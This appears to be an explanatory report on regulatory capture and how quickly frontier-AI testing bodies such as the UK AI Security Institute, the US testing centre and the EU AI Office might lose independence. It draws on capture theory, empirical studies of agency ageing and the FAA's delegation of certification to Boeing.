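# How fast do oversight bodies for frontier AI lose their independence?

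## What does it mean for an AI oversight body to be captured?

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry influences its overseer until the overseer's decisions serve the industry at the public's expense. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly in railways, airlines, drugs and banking. It became relevant to artificial intelligence after 2023, when governments began setting up small technical bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Private evaluators now do similar work. All of these bodies check a handful of very rich companies, and they get much of their information about a model from the company that built it.

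Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, and argued that anyone alleging it should provide three things. The first is an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be wrong. The second is evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted. The third is evidence that the industry deliberately sought this shift and was effective enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

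People who allege capture often fail to show that the industry acted to influence the decision. It is not enough that the industry gained from a ruling or had a motive to seek it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which limited the room for new stations, and the decision became a textbook case of capture. But according to Moss and Carpenter in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, there is no evidence that the existing broadcasters applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

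Companies rarely leave a record of their intentions, so this strict standard may miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss accept. It is also poorly suited to measuring speed, since proof of intent may surface years after the decisions changed, or never. This report therefore uses a separate word, drift, for gradual movement toward capture. Drift is a change per year, per staff replacement or per inspection, and a researcher can look for it before anyone has proved a motive.

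Most AI overseers issue no licences, so the decisions to watch are which models a body tests, for how long and for which dangers, and what it publishes. Judging those decisions requires an account of the public interest that is specific enough to dispute. One might be that a testing body should report any finding that a model gives a novice substantial help toward a biological weapon, in time for governments to act.

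### Weak and strong capture

Capture comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter express the main dividing line as an inequality. Let B be the public benefit of a regulation, K its cost, C the benefit lost to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worthwhile when B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

and weak when C is too small to tip the balance. Take a scheme with B = 100, K = 40 and η = 10. Capture that destroys 30 units of benefit leaves a net gain of 30, so the public is short-changed but still better off with the scheme than without it. Capture that destroys 60 leaves nothing, and the public would do better to scrap the scheme or start again.

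Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so they favour repairing captured bodies over abolishing them. It is less clear that their view holds for bodies that mainly produce information. A testing body costs little, but if it issues a clean report that it should not have, officials and customers may relax, and then they are worse off than if nobody had tested the model.

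Capture can also make oversight either stricter or weaker. Early theorists worried that established firms would obtain strict rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades is "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Both concerns come up in AI policy, often from people with something to gain.

### Reward and outlook

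The traditional account attributes capture to rewards. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for its budget, or answer to legislators whom those firms support, and its staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The legal scholar James Kwak thinks this account is incomplete. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes regulators who sincerely try to serve the public but have absorbed the industry's idea of what the public needs.

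Kwak attributes this "cultural capture" to regulators being more willing to accept the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. The support comes largely from experiments. Swiss officer trainees assigned to platoons at random trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. In a story from 2010, a man who worked for a large bank's regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook him for one of the visiting staff of the new US consumer finance bureau.

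A trivia quiz is far removed from a regulatory decision, and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that outlook settled the outcome. A shared outlook is also not always capture in the strict sense. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to it as to bribery: the firms must have set out to shape the climate of opinion, and the public must have been harmed. An evaluator who used to work at an AI company may think like one without anyone having tried to influence her. The distinction matters for remedies, because a rule against gifts or job offers does not address an outlook acquired this way.

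### What looks like capture and isn't

Suppose a government institute tests a new model and publishes a report with no warning about biological weapons, although many outsiders expected one. Here are four ways that could have happened.

- **Capture.** The testers found a danger. The company hinted that its next model would arrive late unless the passage came out, and the institute gave way, as it had the previous time.
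- **Political control.** The testers found a danger, and a minister struck out the passage to protect a trade negotiation. No company had asked for this.
- **Lack of staff or skill.** The institute had two biologists and nine days, and they missed it.
- **Legitimate learning.** The company's engineers showed that the test had scored harmless textbook answers as dangerous. The testers reran it, agreed, and dropped a warning that would have been wrong.

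An outsider sees the same missing paragraph in all four cases. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley told a US Senate subcommittee that the crucial question is whether an agency would have done its job more zealously without the industry's pressure, but he thought the answer was usually unknowable (Bagley 2010, *Protecting the Public Interest*). Capture is therefore hard to prove, and an honest agency has no good way to disprove it.

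The categories also overlap. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency was largely following President Reagan's well-known preferences when many observers thought it was putting industry first. Bagley quotes two political scientists who called the agency "not so much captured by industry as donated to it". When a government and an industry want the same thing, their influence is hard to distinguish, but the remedies differ. Banning officials from taking industry jobs will not stop a minister from pressuring them, and a director whom no minister can dismiss may still hope for a job at the company. Understaffing also makes capture easier, since an agency without its own experts has to rely on what the industry tells it.

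Relying on the industry's word is sometimes the best option, though. Moss and Carpenter draw on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that in complex fields a regulator acting in good faith may depend on firms for information and produce results that favour them. Even then, he showed, the public may be better off than under a ban or no regulation.

An oversight body can have formal independence without actual independence, or the reverse. Formal independence is what the rules provide, such as fixed terms for directors and protected budgets. Actual independence is how freely the body makes decisions in practice.

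### The overseers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best documented oversight body. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of an earlier taskforce. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The institute cannot compel companies to do anything, and its work depends on access to frontier models. Companies had pledged this access to the taskforce, and the government said it would "seek" it for the institute. Taxpayers fund the institute, which reports that it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and that it tests leading companies' models before release.

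Its American counterpart also dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute. It has since been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It is publicly funded. It started with no legal power to demand a model, and its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that its staff now answer to the White House. On its face, this is political control rather than capture.

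The EU AI Office has far stronger legal powers. The European Commission set it up in early 2024, with EU money, to supervise companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The Office therefore doesn't have to rely on companies to grant access voluntarily. But it is a department of the Commission, which is also responsible for promoting Europe's AI industry, so it has little formal independence from politicians.

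Third-party evaluators are private organisations that test or audit a company's models or controls. METR, a Californian non-profit, began in 2022 as a team within another research group and became independent in 2023. Apollo Research started in London in 2023. Such groups cannot compel companies to do anything, and they test the models of companies that let them in. Some are funded by donations and others charge the companies fees. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business. It concedes the risk in charging fees, which is that regulators with services to sell might help their customers cheat on the government's goals.

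### Why these bodies look exposed

Fast innovation, firms that know far more than their regulators, and concentrated resources all make an industry more prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats AI as a prime example and uses this to warn against hasty legislation. That inference needs care, because capture can also produce weak rules.

A testing institute that oversees only five or six important companies has much more to lose from falling out with one of them than an inspectorate that oversees a thousand factories. This is especially true where access is voluntary and a company can respond to an unwelcome report by sending its next model late. Testers can understand this risk without any company making a threat.

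Expertise is scarce, and most experts work for the companies. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The founding plan also provided for companies to second staff to the institute. It is hard to see how else a government could have built a competent testing body quickly, but Kwak would expect the institute's outlook to converge with the companies' under these conditions. Pay also encourages convergence. A good researcher can earn several times a government salary at one of the companies under test, which makes a job there tempting and, on Kwak's account, gives the better-paid side some authority when the two sides deal with each other.

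*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), published when these oversight bodies were new, was the first systematic attempt to sort the channels of influence in AI policy. It lists 15 channels. Eleven act directly on policymakers, among them lobbying, donations, job moves, control of information and Kwak's three cultural mechanisms. The other four work through academics, the media, public opinion or private bodies such as auditors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues then interviewed 17 experts on US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems and yardsticks people discuss; 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 the capture of academics and 9 the management of information. The counts reflect the experts' concerns in 2024 and don't show that any of these methods worked.

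A larger catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24% of the 25 articles that researchers had picked because they dealt with capture, but in 5% of the 75 Reuters stories sampled from the months around three international AI summits. Identifying the mechanisms was also difficult. Two annotators working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

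The bigger difficulty is that the catalogue includes conduct that may not be capture. One of its most common categories covers companies that break or stretch existing copyright, privacy or antitrust law. That may be serious misconduct, but breaking a law does not in itself capture whoever enforces it. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not establish any effect on regulatory outcomes. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the study offers many examples of industry action but does not show whether it changed any overseer's decisions.

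## Do regulators become more captured as they get older?

The best-known theory of how capture develops treats it as a kind of ageing. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described the life cycle of US regulatory commissions in four stages: gestation, youth, maturity and old age.

During gestation, a grievance builds up over many years, such as farmers' complaints about railway rates, until a reform movement is strong enough to make the legislature act. The industry is strong too, so the resulting law is a compromise and often vague about what the new commission should achieve. In its youth, the commission is aggressive but inexperienced, and the companies' lawyers challenge its powers in court. It also loses political support, because the reformers think they won when the law passed and politicians move on to other causes.

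In Bernstein's account, a commission moves from youth to maturity because it has no allies outside the industry and so tends to avoid conflict. Bernstein placed capture in maturity, when staff rely on precedent and routine, try to stay on good terms with the companies, and start to see themselves as the industry's managers rather than its police. In old age, the procedures harden and the commission mostly protects the industry as it stands, until a scandal or an emergency forces the legislature to step in.

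In Bernstein's theory, commissions decline mainly because the public loses interest while the industry does not. Age itself has very little effect, so a commission should stay vigorous for fifty years if the public stays interested that long. Bernstein also gave the stages no fixed length, which makes the theory hard to refute. A commission that is still combative after thirty years might be an exception, or it might be maturing slowly.

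In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein objected that specialists had "freely generalized" about industries capturing their regulators. He wrote that the idea had gained credence partly through repetition, and that in-depth studies of an industry's effect on its regulator were rare. He did observe that recent presidents had given little thought to whom they appointed to the commissions, which fits his account of fading support. But he did not include an agency's youth among the seven conditions that he expected to make regulation more effective and listed for others to test. Those conditions included backing from political leaders, some competition within the industry, and permits that are not worth too much to the companies holding them.

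### Capture through repeated dealing

Economists later offered a different explanation of the life cycle, based on private dealings between a regulator and a firm. In *What anti-corruption policy can learn from theories of sector regulation*, Estache and Wren-Lewis (2010) distinguish the capture of decisions from the capture of information. A firm captures a decision when, for instance, it bribes a regulator to allow a higher price. It captures information when it gets a supervisor to withhold something the decision-maker would want to know.

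In the standard model of captured information, a regulator sometimes discovers a firm's true costs and can prove them. It cannot invent a finding, but it can hide one by reporting that it was unable to establish the costs. An AI testing institute is in much the same position if it has found a dangerous capability and could report the result as inconclusive.

A regulator's silence is worth money to the firm, so the firm can offer a favour in return. But neither side can go to court to enforce a corrupt bargain. If the two were never going to meet again, the firm would not return the favour once the regulator had stayed silent, and a regulator who foresaw this would report the truth. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (David Martimort, 1999) therefore traces capture to repeated dealing, because a firm that expects to need the regulator again has a reason to keep its word.

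With a good deal of simplification, the logic fits in one line. Say that the regulator's silence is worth R to the firm each year and costs the regulator s, which might be a lost bonus, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The firm promises a favour worth b once the regulator has kept quiet. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be today's value of one unit of benefit due next year, marked down for the wait and for the chance that the two sides will no longer be dealing with each other. A firm that breaks its promise saves b now but loses R − b in every later year, a loss worth δ(R − b)/(1 − δ) today. Comparing the two shows that the firm will keep any promise up to b = δR. The regulator wants at least s. A bargain that suits both is therefore possible when

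s ≤ δR

Suppose that R is 100, s is 60 and δ is 0.9. The firm can credibly promise up to 90, which is more than s. If the regulator has an even chance of handling a different firm next year, δ halves to 0.45. The firm can then credibly promise at most 45, which is less than s, so the bargain fails.

This inequality has no term that grows with the regulator's age, so it can hold from the first day. Time matters partly because the parties learn. A firm doesn't know at first whether a new regulator is open to an arrangement, and a clumsy offer could be disastrous. In Martimort's model, how regulation develops and where it ends up depend on how patient the legislature, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each of them knows.

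Time also matters because the legislature can respond. It can raise s by rewarding regulators who report what they find, which is expensive, or reduce R by trimming the regulator's discretion, for example by replacing case-by-case judgment with fixed rules, so that less money depends on what the regulator reports. Trimming discretion in year ten makes silence less valuable that year and also weakens the firm's promises in years one to nine, because those promises were credible only while there was something left to gain. Trimming it in year one has only the immediate benefit. A legislature that plans ahead would therefore leave a young regulator fairly free and tighten the rules later.

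In Bernstein's account, an old commission is rigid and captured. In Martimort's model, an old agency may be rigid because the legislature has kept it from being captured, and the public is harmed by clumsy rules rather than by favours to the industry. An outside observer might not be able to tell the two agencies apart.

Staff turnover may not protect an agency much from capture, even though new officials have no history with the firm. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with good jobs rather than hidden payments. Everyone can see the jobs, so new officials can trust the firm to reward leniency without ever having dealt with it.

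### What the tests found

All of that is theory, and it can't show how often such bargains happen. Tests of whether agencies really decline with age are scarce.

The economist George Stigler found that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, protected established carriers from the new trucking industry in the 1920s and 1930s. He concluded that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Weingast (1978), in the Caltech doctoral thesis *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, pointed out that a commission that reformers had created and the industry had later won over would have acted the same way by then. To tell whether an agency served the industry from the start or was won over later, a researcher has to track who benefits over the agency's whole life.

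Weingast's own test used budgets. He argued that it costs an agency more to help scattered consumers than to help an organised industry, so the money Congress provides should indicate whom Congress wants the agency to serve. He compared three accounts:

- **Cartel by design.** The industry gets the agency it wanted from the start.
- **Life cycle.** The agency begins by serving the public and ends by serving the industry.
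- **Political cycles.** The agency drifts toward the industry when voters lose interest, but recovers if they take up the issue again.

He applied the test to consumer product safety, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. His own account, political cycles, fitted best in every case except the Food and Drug Administration, where none of the three accounts worked.

Weingast called these results tentative, and the short periods he covered are one good reason to treat them that way. His budget tables span three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the workplace safety agency. The longest, for the Federal Trade Commission, spans thirteen. Three years of budgets from a new agency can't do much to test a theory about decades of decline. Budgets also show what Congress wanted, which may not be what the staff did. His simpler and more persuasive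 point is that some agencies had gone back to serving the public after years of serving only producers, which a one-way process of ageing cannot explain.

Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed the political support, industry relationships and rigidity of eight regulatory agencies over their whole lifetimes. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, and they became neither more captured nor more rigid. This is the most direct evidence against Bernstein's theory. The finding on rigidity is also hard to reconcile with Martimort's paper, which came out two decades later.

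However, eight agencies is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from all regulators and none had declined, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 31% of regulators declining. Meier and Plumlee's study is good evidence that capture is not an inevitable part of growing old, but it doesn't rule out that a substantial minority of agencies get worse.

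The theory that had "dominated" discussion of regulation, in Meier and Plumlee's words, rested on surprisingly little evidence. Evidence on capture in general was also weak, which Moss and Carpenter describe as a long-standing "open secret". They cite the legal scholar Richard Posner's complaint in 1974 that empirical research had not been systematic.

### Why age is hard to isolate

Collecting more agencies would not by itself make a comparison of old and young ones reliable, because many agencies don't last, and those that do are not a random selection.

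*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, about 59%, had been terminated by the end of the period. That is roughly four terminations a year for every hundred agencies. One of the main causes was a change of party in Congress or the White House, which gave an agency's old opponents the chance to end it. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) found that more than half of the 63 federal organisations created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term lasted no longer than 12 years, and 16 still existed in 2007. Both studies cover all kinds of public bodies, so the rates may be different for regulators.

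Which bodies survive matters because independence can itself affect survival. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body, may have been closed sooner because of its candour. Its predictions about cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and the main conservative farm lobby had consistently opposed it. The Eisenhower administration terminated it in the 1950s.

Studying only the agencies that survive can badly distort estimates of capture. Suppose governments create 100 agencies and 40 of them are captured within twenty years, a rate of 40%. If reformers then abolish half of the captured agencies, a researcher who studies the survivors will find that 20 of 80, or 25%, are captured. If the industry's allies instead abolish half of the independent ones, the researcher will find that 40 of 70, or 57%, are captured.

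Legal protection also distorts the comparison between old and young agencies. In Boin and colleagues' data, organisations created by law had lasted an average of 37 years, compared with 8.5 years for the eight created by executive or departmental order. Old agencies are therefore more likely than young ones to have been set up with a solid legal basis. If that basis also helps them resist pressure, old agencies will look less captured even if age itself has no effect.

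It is unclear when an agency's age should reset to zero. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counts this as a termination. Under Bernstein's theory, the answer depends on whether the change revived public interest in the subject, and under Martimort's, on whether the same people kept dealing with the same firms. An agency that has just been through a scandal may also behave like a much younger one, even if its name stays the same. The US testing centre for AI has had three names in three years, but Lewis would not count a change of name alone as a termination.

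An agency that finds fewer violations every year may have become more lenient, or the companies may have learned to follow the rules. Bernstein noted in 1961 that no company wants to sell an unsafe vaccine, so a safety regulator and a manufacturer may agree about most things for good reasons. His example was the vaccine programme at the US National Institutes of Health, which dealt with a small number of manufacturers, stayed in close touch with them, worked mostly by discussion and rarely went to court. Bernstein thought it was more effective than the Food and Drug Administration, which had to police thousands of firms at arm's length, although a critic could take each of the programme's features as a symptom of capture. He offered this as a hypothesis and had not measured it, but it complicates the idea that an overseer with only a few companies to watch must be the most exposed to capture.

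A regulator that learns may also treat established firms better without being captured. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models product approval, chiefly of drugs, as a series of decisions about when to stop gathering evidence and approve the product. He uses the model to ask whether an agency that no producer controls could still favour large firms. A reviewer who has checked forty sound applications from one company, for example, has some reason to spend less time on the next. Less scrutiny would be dangerous if the next product were of a new kind, as a new generation of AI models may be.

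### What a good measure would need

Asking people whether a regulator is captured is the cheapest way to measure capture, but probably the worst. Estache and Wren-Lewis warn that perceptions of corruption may be systematically biased, and that the most damaging forms may go unnoticed. This risk is greatest when a captured regulator hides information, because outsiders won't notice a finding that was successfully hidden.

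Counting an agency's decisions is better, but each count depends on both how well the firm behaves and how strict the overseer is. If an inspector finds 20 faults at a plant in year one and 10 in year ten, the plant may have improved or the inspector may have become more lenient, and the counts alone don't show which.

Capture is much easier to detect when two overseers inspect the same site. If one inspector finds 10 faults at a plant and another finds 16 in the same year, the state of the plant cannot explain the gap. Differences in method or luck still could, so a researcher needs many such pairs. US banking provides them, because state and federal examiners check the same banks.

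The alternative is to compare one overseer before and after a rule changes. If inspectors become stricter just after a ban on taking industry jobs, and similar inspectors outside the ban do not, the ban is a plausible cause. The comparison group matters because a scandal that leads to a new rule usually frightens inspectors outside the ban too.

Both designs measure differences in strictness, and the stricter overseer isn't always right. Bernstein warned that regulators' goals are least settled where the controversy is greatest, so the law may not specify how strict a regulator should be. Later events can help show which overseer was right. If the banks that one examiner rated more generously later fail more often, that examiner was too generous.

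To isolate the effect of age, a researcher would need an old overseer and a new one to check the same firms for years, then see whether the gap between their findings changed. AI models are unusually well suited to this because two institutes can test identical copies of a model without seeing each other's results, whereas a bank or a reactor changes between visits. The comparison would work best if both institutes had the same access and published everything they found, but voluntary testing agreements do not guarantee either.

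Until someone does this, an overseer's age should barely change anyone's estimate of how captured it is. An agency can be captured early, since a bargain between regulator and firm can be worth keeping from the first year and public attention can fade in the second, and capture isn't inevitable as an agency gets older. Forecasts for the AI bodies, including the yearly hazard rate later in this report, therefore need something more specific than age, such as how long the same testers have worked with the same company and what they stand to gain from staying on good terms with it.

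## How did the US aviation regulator come to depend on the firms it checks?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees a few very large firms, and its staff deal with the same ones for years. Congress created it in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The founding law required the agency both to keep flying safe and to encourage the growth of civil aviation. Critics argued for decades that these duties conflicted. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote the industry.

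That duty was probably not the main reason the FAA favoured industry, because the agency's outlook seems not to have changed after Congress changed the law in 1996. In 2003 the FAA launched a Customer Service Initiative, which defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, later examined the results. Its *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) concluded that managers appeared to have fostered a culture in which the airlines, rather than the flying public, were the main customer.

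### Southwest Airlines

The 2008 audit followed a scandal at Southwest Airlines. The FAA required airlines to check older Boeing 737s for cracks in the fuselage, a rule that followed a 1988 accident in which an airliner lost a large part of its hull in flight. On 15 March 2007, Southwest told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline that it had missed some of these checks. The inspector should have made sure the airline grounded the 46 affected aircraft. Instead, he encouraged Southwest to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a penalty. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights over eight days. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

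Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had reported to this same principal inspector. He had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks. (The FAA later required a two-year wait before such moves.) Two other FAA inspectors reported what had happened. After an anonymous complaint against one of them, the FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months, although nobody substantiated the complaint. The principal inspector, who admitted letting the aircraft fly, was transferred to another office.

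The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA office and Southwest. The problem predated the 2007 incident. One of the whistleblowers had raised concerns in 2003. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years. At a congressional hearing reported in MPR News' *too cozy* (2008), committee chairman James Oberstar called the problem "a systemic breakdown of the oversight role". The FAA accepted most of DOT OIG's recommendations but refused to rotate supervisors between airlines.

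### How delegation works

The person who let the Southwest aircraft fly was an FAA employee, but in aircraft manufacturing, many of the people who make decisions for the FAA work for the manufacturer. US law allows this delegation, and the FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years. Other countries' regulators do the same, for the sensible reason that the engineers who built a new aircraft know it best.

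Between 2005 and 2009 the FAA moved to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, which gives the authority to a company rather than to individual engineers. It works roughly like this for a new design:

1. The manufacturer plans how it will show that the aircraft meets each safety rule. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate.
2. The manufacturer's engineers produce the tests and calculations. A designee, who is an employee of the same manufacturer, decides on the FAA's behalf whether they satisfy the rule.
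3. The manufacturer's managers and advisers pass information from the designees to the FAA.
4. The FAA reviews the designees' work, concentrating on what it considers risky, and approves the design.

The manufacturer pays the designees, supervises them and controls their careers. That was also true of many designees under the old system, but the FAA appointed those engineers itself and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed its own designees, about 1,500 in all, and they dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. The FAA wanted this arrangement partly because individual designees were sending its experts too many questions.

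A designee may therefore face pressure from a manager who wants an approval on time, and have no easy way to tell the FAA. Designees may also have to judge work they helped prepare. One engineer described in a Senate Commerce Committee document was responsible for preparing General Electric's engines for a test and also for conducting the test for the FAA.

Under delegation, a firm already pays the designee's salary, so it can influence her without the kind of secret bargain that Martimort modelled. Believing that speaking up would hurt her career is enough to keep her quiet.

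### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing the 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of the FAA's role. It called the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture.

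In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The share rose by roughly 15 percentage points a year, much faster than anything in Bernstein's life cycle. This count gives trivial and critical tasks equal weight, though, and a regulator may reasonably delegate more work as a design becomes familiar. But the tasks the FAA delegated included safety documents for MCAS, which was new. An international team of aviation authorities also found that the FAA had let Boeing approve many of its own certification plans, which did not appear to be common practice with other companies.

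Boeing's designees knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In a simulator, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. Several designees knew about the test but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. Another designee had asked in 2016 whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing's engineers concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement, and the question never reached the FAA.

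Some of the secrecy was deliberate. According to a 2013 Boeing record, staff were concerned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". The company decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a designee approved. Boeing's lawyers later pointed out that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

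Two surveys suggest that pressure was widespread. In Boeing's own survey of its designees in November 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In an FAA survey conducted from October 2019 to February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the 7,147 safety staff invited to the FAA survey replied, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to do so. The FAA survey also took place after the crashes, when staff had good reason to be critical, whereas Boeing's took place before them.

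### Capture, or too few engineers?

A simpler explanation is that the FAA had too few staff to do the job. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. There were about 62 designees for each engineer. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new to the work. The agency also had no good method for estimating how many staff it needed, according to DOT OIG (2015), and its inspectors often found paperwork errors rather than serious risks. In the FAA survey, 52% of respondents said that safety work lacked resources.

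If the FAA is merely short of experts, its managers should generally accept what those experts find when they do examine a problem, but if the agency is captured, managers should overrule them when the company objects.

The MCAS case fits the first explanation better. FAA managers did not have to suppress warnings, because the experts who might have objected mostly did not know how the software worked. This was partly because Boeing hadn't told them and partly because the FAA's offices didn't talk to each other. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew in 2016 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but they did not tell the offices responsible for pilot training or for overseeing Boeing.

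Capture explains two other cases better. FAA specialists objected to the rudder cable protection on Boeing's 737 MAX and the lightning protection on its 787, and senior managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. A lack of engineers can't explain why managers rejected the work of the engineers they had. An employee complained in the FAA survey that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The specialists may have been wrong, and these are only two disputes among a great many decisions. The Southwest case also fits capture better, since the airline had told the inspector about the missed checks.

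Industry influence may have partly caused the shortage. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on delegation co-chaired the resulting committee, and the FAA used the committee's recommendations to expand the programme. In 2017 unions representing FAA engineers objected that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. The unions had jobs to protect, but if their figure was right, the shortage was partly a choice. However, Congress encouraged that choice, and there is no direct evidence that Boeing tried to keep the FAA's staff small.

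By Carpenter and Moss's test, then, the case for capture is good for some decisions but weak for the agency as a whole. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general's February 2021 audit supports the report's most important finding, whether or not that finding amounts to capture. The audit also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that designees were "adequately independent", according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

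US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating more. Whatever capture there was did not wipe out the benefits of regulation, so it was probably weak rather than strong in Moss and Carpenter's terms. But the safety record also made people complacent, and it provides little evidence about the danger of a new design that has not yet flown.

### Repairs and reversals

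After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which certify that each finished aircraft is safe to fly and are separate from design approval. The FAA also kept the checks on the redesigned MCAS for itself before it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to fix several weaknesses in delegation. It required the FAA to approve individual designees at large manufacturers, banned companies from interfering with them, and protected their right to speak directly to the agency. Manufacturers also had to disclose more about safety-critical systems. But the law kept delegation, and the companies continued to pay the designees.

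In December 2021 the Senate Commerce Committee (2021) sent the FAA accounts from whistleblowers who said designees were still under pressure to approve designs that might break the rules. An expert panel required by the new law made 53 recommendations in February 2024, 44 of them to Boeing and seven to the FAA, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel found that designees could still face retaliation under Boeing's reorganised system, especially in decisions about pay and layoffs.

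In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. That October, the inspector general found that the agency's oversight of Boeing's production was ineffective and that it had no criteria for deciding when to give Boeing back its delegated powers, as AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded that poor FAA surveillance had contributed to the blowout.

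The FAA began returning those powers three months later. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with the FAA (FAA, 2025). It restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, seven years after withdrawing it for the MAX and four years after doing so for the 787 (FAA, 2026). The FAA also let production rise to 47 MAX aircraft a month by that summer, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

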